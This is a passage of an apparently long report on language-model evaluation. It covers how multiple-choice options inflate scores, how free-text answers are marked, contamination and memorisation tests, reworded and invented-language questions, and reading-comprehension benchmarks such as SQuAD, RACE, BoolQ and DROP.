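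Picking the option nearest to a wrong answer accounted for about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. It can also hide why a model made an error. On the entropy question, Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 J/K and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K. Its arithmetic was correct, but it had left out the surroundings. Someone who saw only the chosen letter might suspect an arithmetic slip instead. The conference summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* reports that a model's wrong choice is often misleading in this way.

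Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice remained a good proxy for models' performance elsewhere as long as the models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. A tester can therefore keep multiple choice, which is easy to mark, and still remove much of the help that the options give.

That finding has two limits. Reasoning models start reasoning again when the options appear, so the test works cleanly only for non-reasoning models and Qwen3, which has a setting that turns reasoning off. The test also compared multiple-choice answers with free-text answers to the same questions, not with tasks such as summarising a report. Some models reached the right answer and then picked the wrong letter, so the researchers gave credit if either the free-text answer or the letter was correct.

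Answer options can also hurt a model's performance. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes an experiment with HiToM, a test of whether models can track what characters in a story believe. Reasoning models did substantially better when the researchers removed the options. With the options visible, they often searched for reasons to justify one of them and lost track of the story. But removing the options lowered the score of Qwen3-8B without reasoning from 55.7% to 51.0%.

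### When "none of the above" replaces an option

Elimination works only if one of the options is correct. Raman and colleagues removed this guarantee by replacing one option in each question with "No other option is correct". For questions with k options, the new option replaced the correct one in one question out of k and a wrong one in the rest, so with four options it was correct a quarter of the time.

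In the choices-only test, this change cut reasoning models' lead over the others from 12.6 points to 5.3. Reasoning models chose the new option 56% of the time, compared with 30% for the others, and their written reasoning often treated the task as a trick question. Even when they had the question and had already reasoned about it, most reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower than in the ordinary format.

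When the correct answer was missing, the largest DeepSeek R1 model in the study chose "none of the above" 58% of the time and a wrong option the other 42%. It wrongly chose "none of the above" in only 6% of the cases where a correct option was present. QwQ and the Phi-4 reasoning models chose "none of the above" in only 12% to 36% of the cases where the correct answer was missing.

Making the wrong options harder is a less reliable fix. With the questions hidden, most non-reasoning models gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's, but still beat chance. Reasoning models gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than non-reasoning models did from MMLU's.

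### Knowledge in choices-only answers

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), which appeared at the language-technology conference ACL in 2026, questions whether choosing the right option without seeing the question is necessarily a fault. The researchers tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. Each model answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without reasoning.

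All the models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was shown, but in only 15 of 36 when it was hidden. Giving GPT-5 Mini more time to reason made its written reasoning longer but barely raised its score from the options alone. Adding "I don't know" as an option usually lowered scores by a few points and left them above chance.

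To find out how models chose their answers, one researcher read 180 pieces of reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B wrote on ARC questions, and grouped the strategies the models used. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of the pieces, with 93% agreement.

| Strategy | Example with the question hidden |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Noticing that an option about needing energy to survive is generally true |
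| Eliminating false options | Rejecting a food chain in which spiders eat grass |
| Finding patterns | Noticing that three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | Deciding that it asks how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | Choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number |

Only the last of these bypasses the skills the questions are meant to test. On ARC, models used shallow cues more often when they failed than when they succeeded. On MMLU, no strategy clearly predicted whether a model would succeed.

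When a model guessed the hidden MMLU question and then chose the correct option, its guess matched the meaning of the original 77% of the time, compared with 13% when it chose a wrong option. On ARC, the figures were 83% and 9%. These figures cover only the answers in which the model wrote down a guess, so they don't mean that models reconstructed 77% of the MMLU questions they got right.

Reconstructing a question this way takes real knowledge, unless the model has seen the question before. Balepur and colleagues could not rule that out, although no guess matched an original question word for word. They also could not be sure that the written reasoning showed how a model reached its answer, although two checks were reassuring. GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the reasoning over 90% of the time. When the researchers planted oddities in the options, such as a duplicated answer, the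 models always either mentioned them or changed their choice.

Changing one option can fix a question whose options give away the answer. In one example, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The question, which was hidden from the model, asked which best demonstrated a reaction that gives off heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because the other items belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers changed "car engine" to "gas stove", Gemini wrongly chose the glass bottle.

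### What the two studies show about knowledge and reading

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Raman and colleagues show that many models can pick an answer they can't produce, but Balepur and colleagues show that picking it may still take knowledge of the subject.

Raman and colleagues describe E as accuracy that relies on the options "rather than underlying knowledge", but the formula can't show this. If the model that scored 70% in free text could rule out two of the four options on each remaining question and guessed between the other two, it would score 0.70 + 0.30/2 = 85% with options. All 7.5 points of its "exploitation" would then come from partial knowledge. E also rises if the marking program rejects correct free-text answers because of their form, by 0.75 points for each point of accuracy wrongly lost.

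The evidence from Balepur and colleagues is limited in a different way. A model that sees only the options has to use them, so the result doesn't show how it answers when the question is present. In their separate BenchMarker audit, they found that models were much more accurate on questions they could also solve from the options alone. The options might have helped in both cases, or the models might have been better at those topics.

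Both studies provide little evidence about how well a model reads a document, because most of the questions come with no document and a choices-only test usually leaves out only a sentence or two. The ability to reconstruct a likely question from four options could even be a problem in a summariser, which might fill gaps in a policy paper with what such papers usually contain.

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, which studies elimination on both reading and knowledge tests. For QuALITY, which asks questions about long passages, they removed the questions that models could answer without the passage, then grouped five questions about the same passage and pooled their 20 options. The model had to match each question to its answer. A model that recognises the right answer should do as well as before, but one that relied on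 rejecting three weak options now faces many plausible ones. MMLU-Pro questions have no passage, so the researchers grouped them in threes by subject.

| Model | QuALITY, usual format | QuALITY, pooled | MMLU-Pro, usual format | MMLU-Pro, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 78.7% | 69.1% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 69.0% | 56.1% | 44.2% |
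| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 42.6% | 25.0% |

When Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options with answers to questions about other passages, every model did at least as well as in the usual format, so the length of the list was not what made the task harder. The strongest model lost only about three points on QuALITY when they pooled the real options, so elimination probably explains little of its reading score. Elimination explains much more of weak models' scores, and the large gaps that Raman and colleagues measured in 2025 may not hold for the best models of 2026. Pooling still gives the model a list that contains the answer, so it doesn't test whether the model could have written that answer itself.

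A further experiment removed two of the five correct answers from each pool and allowed the model to reply "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose an answer for 17% of the questions whose correct answer had been removed. Seven of the eight open models did so 87% to 100% of the time. Printing "none of these" as an option for each question cut Gemini's rate to 10% and the other models' rates substantially. These models answered with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so they might do better in normal use. But if an official asks how large a fund is and the paper doesn't give the figure, the model needs to tell them so, and high accuracy on answerable questions is weak evidence that it will.

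### Marking free-text answers

Removing the options stops them from helping, but it makes marking harder because a correct answer can take many forms. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which the tested model is given only the question and answers in its own words. A second model is then given the question, that answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers match. The tested model's answer may use different words or add detail, but it must cover everything in the reference, and numbers must agree to within 1%.

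In answer matching, the grader only has to recognise a paraphrase of the reference answer. The common practice of asking a language model to judge an answer with no reference requires the model to determine whether the answer is correct.

Chandak and colleagues measured agreement between marking methods with Scott's π, which corrects for chance. The formula is π = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed rate of agreement and P_e is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two graders each mark 70% of answers correct and agree on 90% of them. They would agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, by chance, so π is 0.32/0.42, or about 0.76.

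They first used difficult mathematics problems from a benchmark called MATH, for which a program can check free-text answers reliably. They compared each marking method with this program:

| Marking method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |

A tiny model that was given the correct answer therefore graded better than a far larger model that wasn't. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the program, the tested model had picked the correct option but could not produce the answer in free text.

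Two of the researchers marked answers by hand for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. Recent matchers agreed with the two researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. The change of format also altered the rankings of models. On GPQA Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 points, and the best model tested in 2025 scored about 60%. Matching cost no more than multiple choice, partly because models wrote longer answers when they were given options.

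A model might also get credit under matching by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. The matcher's instructions allow extra information, which may make this easier, and Chandak and colleagues did not test how reliably matchers reject such answers. They suggest reporting multiple-choice results as well, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only under matching.

Converting questions to free text also changes what a benchmark covers. Many questions make no sense without their options or have several correct answers, and filtering these out removed more than half of the questions. The number of law, psychology and history questions in MMLU-Pro fell sharply, while subjects with numerical answers kept more of theirs. History questions in the original MMLU were the most likely to include a source to read, so a free-text version made this way could test even less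 reading than the original.

Answer matching also needs a reference that covers every acceptable answer. Two good summaries of a policy paper can differ in wording, order and choice of detail, so neither can serve as the reference for the other. Chandak and colleagues suggest having a model grade summaries against a list of criteria instead. Someone then has to decide which of the policy paper's points belong on that list.

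## Telling recall from reading with reworded questions and invented languages

A model trained on a test question may be able to recall the answer instead of working it out from the question or the options. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in training data, could inflate the score on any public benchmark.

### How test questions get into training data

MMLU's questions were online before Hendrycks and colleagues published the whole set with its answers. Developers train models on text from much of the web, so the training data can include a question from the original practice site, a copy of the benchmark's files or a blog post that works through the answer. Developers also train models further on exam-style questions. Some of these may come from a benchmark, and a developer could add test questions on purpose.

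Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine per subject. They counted 13.8% as contaminated, meaning that the search results contained the correct answer and over 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This figure could be too high, because a question on the web isn't necessarily in a model's training data, or too low, because a search engine misses reworded copies.

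Developers try to filter test questions out of training data, mostly by looking for matching strings of text. To study what this misses, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for examples that set the same task as a test question in different words. They found such examples for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming benchmark, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of simpler programming tasks. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of these duplicates. They also found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test, word for word, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed. They did not search for MMLU questions, and these rates don't carry over to MMLU, because people are more likely to independently write the same short programming exercise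 than the same law question.

### Three ways to reach a right answer

One MMLU question asks which disease doctors treat with recombinant alpha-iduronidase. The answer is Hurler syndrome, and a model could reach it in three ways. It could have memorised this exact item, or learned the fact from a pharmacology textbook, as a medical student would. Or, if the question came with a leaflet explaining that the drug replaces an enzyme missing in Hurler syndrome, the model could work out the answer by reading it.

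Memorising the item undermines both knowledge tests and reading tests. Knowing the fact beforehand is a problem only for reading tests, but it is just as serious there, because the model could answer correctly without using the leaflet. The official therefore can't learn from a recalled answer how the model will handle a policy paper it has never seen.

Removing memorised questions makes MMLU a cleaner test of knowledge, but a test of reading has to give the model information it doesn't already have.

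### How much memorised questions can add

Suppose a model has memorised 10% of a benchmark and answers all of those questions correctly, along with 80% of the rest. Its score is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%. Contamination has added only two points, because the model would have got most of the memorised questions right anyway.

In general, if a model has memorised a share m of the questions and gets a share t of the others right, its score is S = m + (1 − m)t. Solving for t gives t = (S − m)/(1 − m). For a model that scores 90%:

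| Share of questions memorised | True rate on the rest |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88.9% |
| 25% | 86.7% |
| 50% | 80.0% |
| 80% | 50.0% |

A model would need to memorise the answers to about 87% of a four-option test to score 90% if it guessed blindly on the rest. Contamination alone is therefore unlikely to explain a very high MMLU score, although it could easily account for a two-point lead over another model.

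The calculation assumes that memorising one question doesn't help with the others, which is sometimes false. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. They then mixed in reworded duplicates at 4 per 10,000 training examples, which they estimate is the natural rate. Accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. There was no gain on a related detective-story test, but this is a weak comparison because Olmo 3 scored near chance on that test.

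The models had apparently learned how MuSR's problems work. MMLU's 57 subjects have much less in common with each other, so I expect a smaller effect there, but this experiment didn't include MMLU.

### Asking models to recite the test

One way to detect memorisation is to show a model part of a question and see if it can supply the rest. In *MMLU-CF*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave 40 models MMLU questions without the answer options. About a tenth of the models reproduced between 1% and 5% of the original options, and the others less than 1%. These figures probably underestimate memorisation, since a model might remember a correct answer without being able to recite the three wrong ones.

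Reddy M and Karmakar made the task easier by hiding only one wrong option. Five of their six models reproduced it exactly in 13% to 21% of cases. But some of those options are easy to guess, such as the fourth in a set where the other three read "True, True", "True, False" and "False, True". The paper's headline figure, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorisation, is much less convincing because it includes partial matches and questions in which the model only filled in one missing word, which a fluent reader can often do.

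The sixth model, DeepSeek-R1, never reproduced anything exactly and scored only 29% on ordinary MMLU questions. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as an unusual form of memorisation. But Zhao and colleagues report an MMLU score of 90.8% for the same model, so a fault in collecting its answers seems more likely.

*KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, checked three newer frontier models, including Gemini 3 Flash, for memorisation by giving them the first 35% of long questions and asking for the rest. It found no strong evidence of memorisation, but the models usually did not try to continue the questions faithfully, so the test had little chance of detecting it.

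### Rewording the same question

If a model relies on having memorised a question, rewording the question should lower its score. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question in six benchmarks and left the answer options unchanged. On MMLU, 28 of 34 models did worse on the paraphrases, five did about the same and one improved. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

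Lunardi and colleagues suspect contamination, partly because models lost accuracy more often on older benchmarks. But that trend comes from six benchmarks and was not statistically significant. A model can also do worse on a reworded question without having seen the original.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, give good reason to take that second explanation seriously. They tested 13 models with free-text answers to factual and mathematical questions. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of the sampled paraphrases meant exactly the same as the original. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original wording of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and averaged 89.7% across all wordings. Its score was 93.6% when each problem was judged by the result that most of its wordings produced. Memorised wording can explain why models did worse on some reworded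 questions, but not why they solved others that they had failed in the original wording.

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded 500 MMLU questions and tested eight open models on them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 81.2% on the original wording. Its score was 23.4% when it had to answer every wording of a question correctly to get credit, and 97.0% when one correct answer was enough.

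The number of rewordings affects both extremes. The average problem in the study had about 20 rewordings, or 21 versions including the original. A model with an independent 5% chance of error on each version would get all 21 right only 34% of the time, while someone guessing among four options would get at least one right 99.8% of the time. Some rewordings also recast the problem for a chef or a detective, and language models, not people, checked that the answer stayed the same.

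A drop in score after rewording is poor evidence of memorisation. It is somewhat better evidence of unreliable reading, because someone who has understood a question should give the same answer when it is reworded.

### New questions and a closed test set

Zhao and colleagues at Microsoft Research built MMLU-CF, a benchmark that replaces all of MMLU's questions. They extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from the web, removed duplicates and badly formed items, and used three language models to check quality. They published half of the final 20,000 questions and kept the other half private as the test set. If a future model scores much higher on the public half, that will suggest contamination.

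The new questions also came from public websites, so Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each one, used a program to shuffle the options, and replaced one option with "None of the other choices" in about half the questions.

GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU but 73.4% on MMLU-CF, and OpenAI's o1 fell from 92.3% to 80.3%. Contamination can't account for the whole drop, because the new questions are also harder. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate difficulty from 0 to 9 and chose questions centred on level 6, whereas nearly a third of MMLU's questions fall below level 4. The answer option "None of the other choices" also adds difficulty, as a similar option did in tests by Raman and colleagues.

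They also applied the same three changes to MMLU itself, which helps to separate the causes. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in per cent.

| Version of the questions | MMLU | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.0 | 79.8 |
| Reworded | 86.1 | 78.6 |
| Reworded and shuffled | 85.0 | 77.9 |
| Also with "None of the other choices" | 79.8 | 73.4 |

More than half of the 14.6-point drop, 8.2 points, occurred before anyone altered a question. Greater difficulty, memorised MMLU items or both could explain those 8.2 points, but the experiment can't show which.

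Rewording and shuffling lowered GPT-4o's score by 3.0 points on MMLU and by 1.9 on the new questions. If the 1.9 points reflect ordinary sensitivity to wording and order, familiarity with MMLU's exact form added roughly the remaining 1.1. The same subtraction gives 1.6 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. These estimates are probably low, though still far below 14.6. Models may have memorised some of the new questions as well, and they can still recall a memorised fact when the question is reworded.

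### Replacing a word with its definition

MMLU-CF is still a test of knowledge, because a model can answer a new pharmacology question from a textbook it was trained on. In *MMLU-SR*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) tried to make models use information in the question by replacing key terms with arbitrary words and defining each one.

In one example, "Hat" replaces "enzyme assay" and is defined as any laboratory technique that measures enzyme activity in a sample. ChatGPT-4 had to choose which disease's carriers Hat can identify, with cystic fibrosis, fragile X syndrome, a form of albinism and Tay-Sachs disease as the options. It correctly chose Tay-Sachs, explaining that the disease involves a missing enzyme.

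Wang and colleagues then replaced the disease names too. They renamed Tay-Sachs "Dummy" and defined it as a rare, progressive genetic disorder. ChatGPT-4 mistook Dummy for Huntington's disease and chose cystic fibrosis. The full percentage results follow the same pattern.

| Model | Original MMLU | Terms replaced in question | Terms replaced in options | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.5 | 79.2 | 75.7 | 69.5 |
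| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.2 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.1 | 71.0 | 65.5 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.5 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 57.6 |

Wang and colleagues offer two reasons why changes to the options hurt more. When only the question changes, the familiar options help the model infer what the question means. Options are also short, so they provide little context for an unfamiliar word.

They conclude that the models understand poorly, but the Tay-Sachs example suggests that even a perfect reader could fail for lack of medical knowledge. Its definition doesn't mention an enzyme, so a reader has to recognise the disease from the description and then remember what causes it. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the definitions, and people corrected about 4% of them.

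One large drop seems to come from a fault in the test. When the options changed, GPT-4o's score on the moral scenarios subject fell from 81.3% to 14.3%, which is far below chance. This subject alone accounts for about five of the twelve points GPT-4o lost across the humanities with the changed options.

When terms were replaced in both the question and the options, GPT-4o lost an average of 6 points on the three school history subjects, whose questions often include a source excerpt, compared with 15 across MMLU and 31 in philosophy. The excerpt may have helped the model work out the unfamiliar words, or the replacements may have changed a smaller share of a long question. If the excerpt helped, GPT-4o depended least on familiar terms in the part of MMLU that is most like a reading test.

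### Languages that no model has seen

An invented language takes the idea further, provided that it is new to the model. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, on 21 existing constructed languages such as Esperanto and Klingon. Some of these languages borrow their vocabulary from natural ones. An English speaker can guess much of the Interlingua phrase "Tote le esseres human nasce libere", but nothing in Kotava looks familiar. Dictionary entries helped Qwen3.5-9B more when it could draw less on what it already knew. With them, it gained 9.8 points on a 100-point translation measure for languages with wholly invented words, and 5.1 for those with borrowed words.

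In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues reported tests that used languages invented for the purpose. Emily Bender and her co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021. Zimmerman and colleagues tested a strong version of the idea, which holds that surface patterns, such as which words tend to appear together, fully explain what models write. They described each language's rules in English, gave no example answers, and designed the rules so that a correct answer would look very unlike ordinary text.

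They ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo 2 32B, Llama 3 70B without chat training, and Qwen3 32B with reasoning on and off. They also searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from the prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

The story tasks tested whether models merely echo their prompts. One prompt listed rare letter pairs but asked for a story in plain English, and another presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language. These pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical story after the first prompt and 57% after the second. Llama's outputs for the two prompts did not differ reliably.

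In the double-verb tasks, models had to add an irrelevant second verb after each verb and mark it with "-qw". When also told that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, every model chose less similar pairs, although some often failed to add the marker.

The translation tasks were the hardest. In one, translate-1, "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, so a model that copies the ending gets the tense wrong. The model had to follow about 15 such rules at once. All the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, and some produced it exactly. Another task, dan-1, had about 17 rules, and its answer was mostly digits and punctuation that did not appear in the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o 0.06, and OLMo and Llama 0.

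Zimmerman and colleagues argue that the successes require "meaning-mediated abstraction". To keep a verb's tense while changing the ending that marks it, a model must represent the tense separately from the letters that express it. The successes are good evidence that some models can apply rules they have only just read. They don't show how often models do this with ordinary documents, and Zimmerman and colleagues don't claim that the models understand as people do.

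Llama 3 70B scores 79.5% on MMLU and 85.6% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, but showed no measurable success on dan-1. Zimmerman and colleagues think the most likely explanation for such discrepancies is that at least some existing benchmarks lack construct validity.

That inference is weaker than the one from the successes. A careful human reader might also lose track of 17 rules, and the study examined only the final output, which doesn't show whether a model misread the rules or understood them and failed to apply them. A comparison within one model is more persuasive. Turning reasoning on raises Qwen3 32B's score on MMLU-Redux, the corrected sample of MMLU, from 85.7% to 90.9%. On dan-1, it raised the median similarity from no more than 0.06 to 0.65. A large difference in applying unfamiliar written rules therefore corresponded to a difference of only about five points on MMLU-Redux.

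## Tests that supply a passage and how much of it must be read

Tests in invented languages force a model to use the rules it has just read, but people rarely need summaries of documents in such languages. Reading-comprehension tests use ordinary prose, mostly from encyclopedias, school exams and news sites. The tester still has to check that the model can't answer without the passage, because it may be able to infer the answer from the question or may have learned it in training.

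### Five ways to ask about a passage

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which a system answers by selecting a stretch of words from a paragraph. Online workers wrote 107,785 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. In a paragraph that describes precipitation as falling under gravity, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the single word "gravity". The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that workers would use their own words, but only 13.6% of a sample of questions required connecting several sentences.

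SQuAD's main score, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words. If P is the share of the system's words that appear in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the system's answer, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Suppose the reference is "within a cloud" and the system answers "cloud". The scoring program ignores articles such as "a", so P is 1, R is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67. Researchers average F1 over all the questions and usually report it out of 100.

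*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains 97,687 four-option questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. In one story, set before postage stamps existed, a girl called Alice hands a letter back to the mailman and says she can't afford the postage. A gentleman pays for her, and she then admits that marks on the envelope had already told her the news. A pupil who stops at her first explanation will say that she returned the letter because she had no money, but the correct option is that she already knew what was in it. Other questions are about a passage's main idea or its author's attitude. Online workers judged that 59% of a sample of RACE questions needed some reasoning, compared with about 20% for SQuAD.

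*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) paired 16,000 yes/no questions, most of them from Google searches, each with a Wikipedia paragraph. One person asked whether the San Jose Sharks had ever won ice hockey's Stanley Cup. According to the paragraph, the team has reached the finals once and lost, so the reader has to infer that the answer is no. The people who typed these questions had not seen the paragraphs, so they could not copy the wording. But annotators for *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) marked 13% of a set of BoolQ questions as unanswerable from the paragraph. One was whether US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, which the paragraph never mentioned.

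DROP tests arithmetic, counting and sorting as well as reading. In one paragraph, a painting sells for $16.3 million, above its high estimate of $12 million, and the reader must calculate the difference. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) let workers submit a question only if an existing reading system got it wrong. On average, a reader needs to find about two separate pieces of a paragraph before working out the answer.

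Every question in these tests is meant to have an answer in the passage, so a system can pick the likeliest-looking phrase without checking that the passage supports it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) therefore added 53,775 unanswerable questions to make SQuAD 2.0. One asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whale hunting. The paragraph mentions the treaty but doesn't name it, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, also mentioned there, looks like an answer. In another case, a television company waives the charge for a service for subscribers who take at least two premium channels, and the question asks which service it gave away unconditionally. A system that names the service has ignored the condition, as a bad summary of a policy paper might.

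A strong system of the time scored 86 F1 on the original SQuAD but only 66 on SQuAD 2.0. On the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, about half of the wrong answers from both systems and people exactly matched the tempting phrase that the question's writer had in mind.

### High scores from systems that read badly

By 2017 the best system scored 84.7 F1 on SQuAD, and people scored 91.2. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested whether such systems could tell a sentence that answers a question from one that merely resembles it. A program changed key words in the question, invented an answer of the right type and combined the two into a statement. Online workers then corrected the grammar and rejected any statement that contradicted the true answer. The researchers added the corrected statement to the end of the SQuAD paragraph.

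One question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the paragraph was John Elway. A sentence added to the paragraph said that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A system that had correctly answered "John Elway" then answered "Jeff Dean".

Average F1 across 16 systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when the test tried adding up to five different sentences to the passage for each question and kept the one that produced the worst answer. Keeping the worst answer also magnifies the effect of ordinary human mistakes, so a fairer comparison uses one added sentence chosen at random. Under that method, human F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2, while the 16 systems averaged about 47.

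These systems were tiny by current standards, so their scores can't be used to judge the models of 2026. A high score on the altered test wouldn't prove that a system understands the text either. Rajpurkar and colleagues noted that systems trained on similar examples were not easily fooled, so a system might learn to ignore one kind of distraction without reading any better.

A year later, Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, removed information from five reading tests by training systems on versions in which either the passages or the questions were random. The version with random passages is a passage-free test, the counterpart of the choices-only test for multiple-choice questions.

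On some of the tests, systems answered certain questions about as well without the passage as with it. In the Children's Book Test, a system is given 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing word in the next one. For missing verbs, one system scored 55.7% without the story and 52.5% with it. Another of the five, bAbI, consists of short stories and questions that a program generates from templates. On one of its 20 tasks, a system scored 91% from the question alone and 93% when it was also given the story.

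SQuAD was much better at requiring both the passage and the question. F1 fell from 79.1 to 4.0 without the real passages and to 14.8 without the real questions. The systems therefore needed SQuAD's paragraphs, but they often didn't need to read them carefully, since Jia and Liang had shown that systems often used the paragraphs only to find words resembling the question.

The minimum score that a system can reach without reading varies greatly between tests:

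| Test | A way to answer without reading the passage | Score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Use patterns in the questions | 4.0 F1 | 91.2 F1 |
| DROP | Use patterns in the questions | 8.6 F1 | 96.4 F1 |
| RACE | Guess among four options | 25% | 95% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Always reply that there is no answer | 48.9 F1 | 89.5 F1 |
| BoolQ | Always answer "yes" | 62.3% | 90% |

The scores in the first two rows come from systems trained on little besides the test's own training questions. A current language model has been trained on most of Wikipedia, so it could score much higher without the passage. Testers have to measure that score again for each model.

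### People can skip the passage too

Someone who knows a little postal history can answer two of the five questions about Alice without reading the story. The two questions are where the first postage stamp was made (England) and who thought of using stamps (Sir Rowland Hill).

Psychologists had already found the same weakness in the SAT, the US college-entrance exam. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave undergraduates the reading questions without the passages, and the students scored well above chance. Those who did better tended to have higher verbal SAT scores, and the questions that were normally hard tended to stay hard. The researchers concluded that the task substantially measured things other than reading comprehension. A later study of the revised exam, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without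 the Passages on the SAT–I*, analyzed the individual questions and classed more than 60% of them as flawed.

In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, a 1993 report from the testing organisation ETS, Powers and Wilson accepted that people can answer some questions without the passage, even on carefully made tests. The implications are less clear. Freedle and Kostin disputed the critics' conclusion in 1994, and the critics defended it in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, citing the high correlation between scores with and without the passages.

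That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. People who read well have usually read a lot, so they know more words and facts and are probably better at inferring a hidden passage from the questions about it. They would tend to score higher both with and without the passage, even if the normal exam measured reading perfectly. The above-chance scores do show that some questions don't require the passage. This matters more for a language model than for a student, because the model has been trained on a large part of the web.

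### Passages that have drifted from the training data

SQuAD, BoolQ and DROP take their passages from Wikipedia, which developers commonly include in training data, so a model may already have seen a passage. That could make the passage easier to read. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested this in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, using eight open models of roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters whose training data is public.

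Researchers took passages from six reading tests and searched Wikipedia's revision histories for versions of them that human editors had changed. For questions whose answer is a phrase from the passage, they checked that the edited version still contained an accepted answer. They then removed every question that a model could answer correctly without the passage.

For each remaining question, a program compared the meaning of the edited passage with Wikipedia text under the same title in the model's training data. It scored the closest match for similarity, where 1 means essentially the same. The researchers sorted the questions into ten bands by similarity and calculated the model's accuracy in each.

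Accuracy generally fell as the passages became less familiar. On BoolQ, OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 71.1% in the most similar band and 12.5% in one of the least similar. The decline persisted when the models reasoned step by step. The decline was less steep on HotpotQA, which requires a reader to combine facts from several articles. Doctoral students who answered samples from four of the tests showed no consistent decline, so the edits probably did not make the passages much harder to understand.

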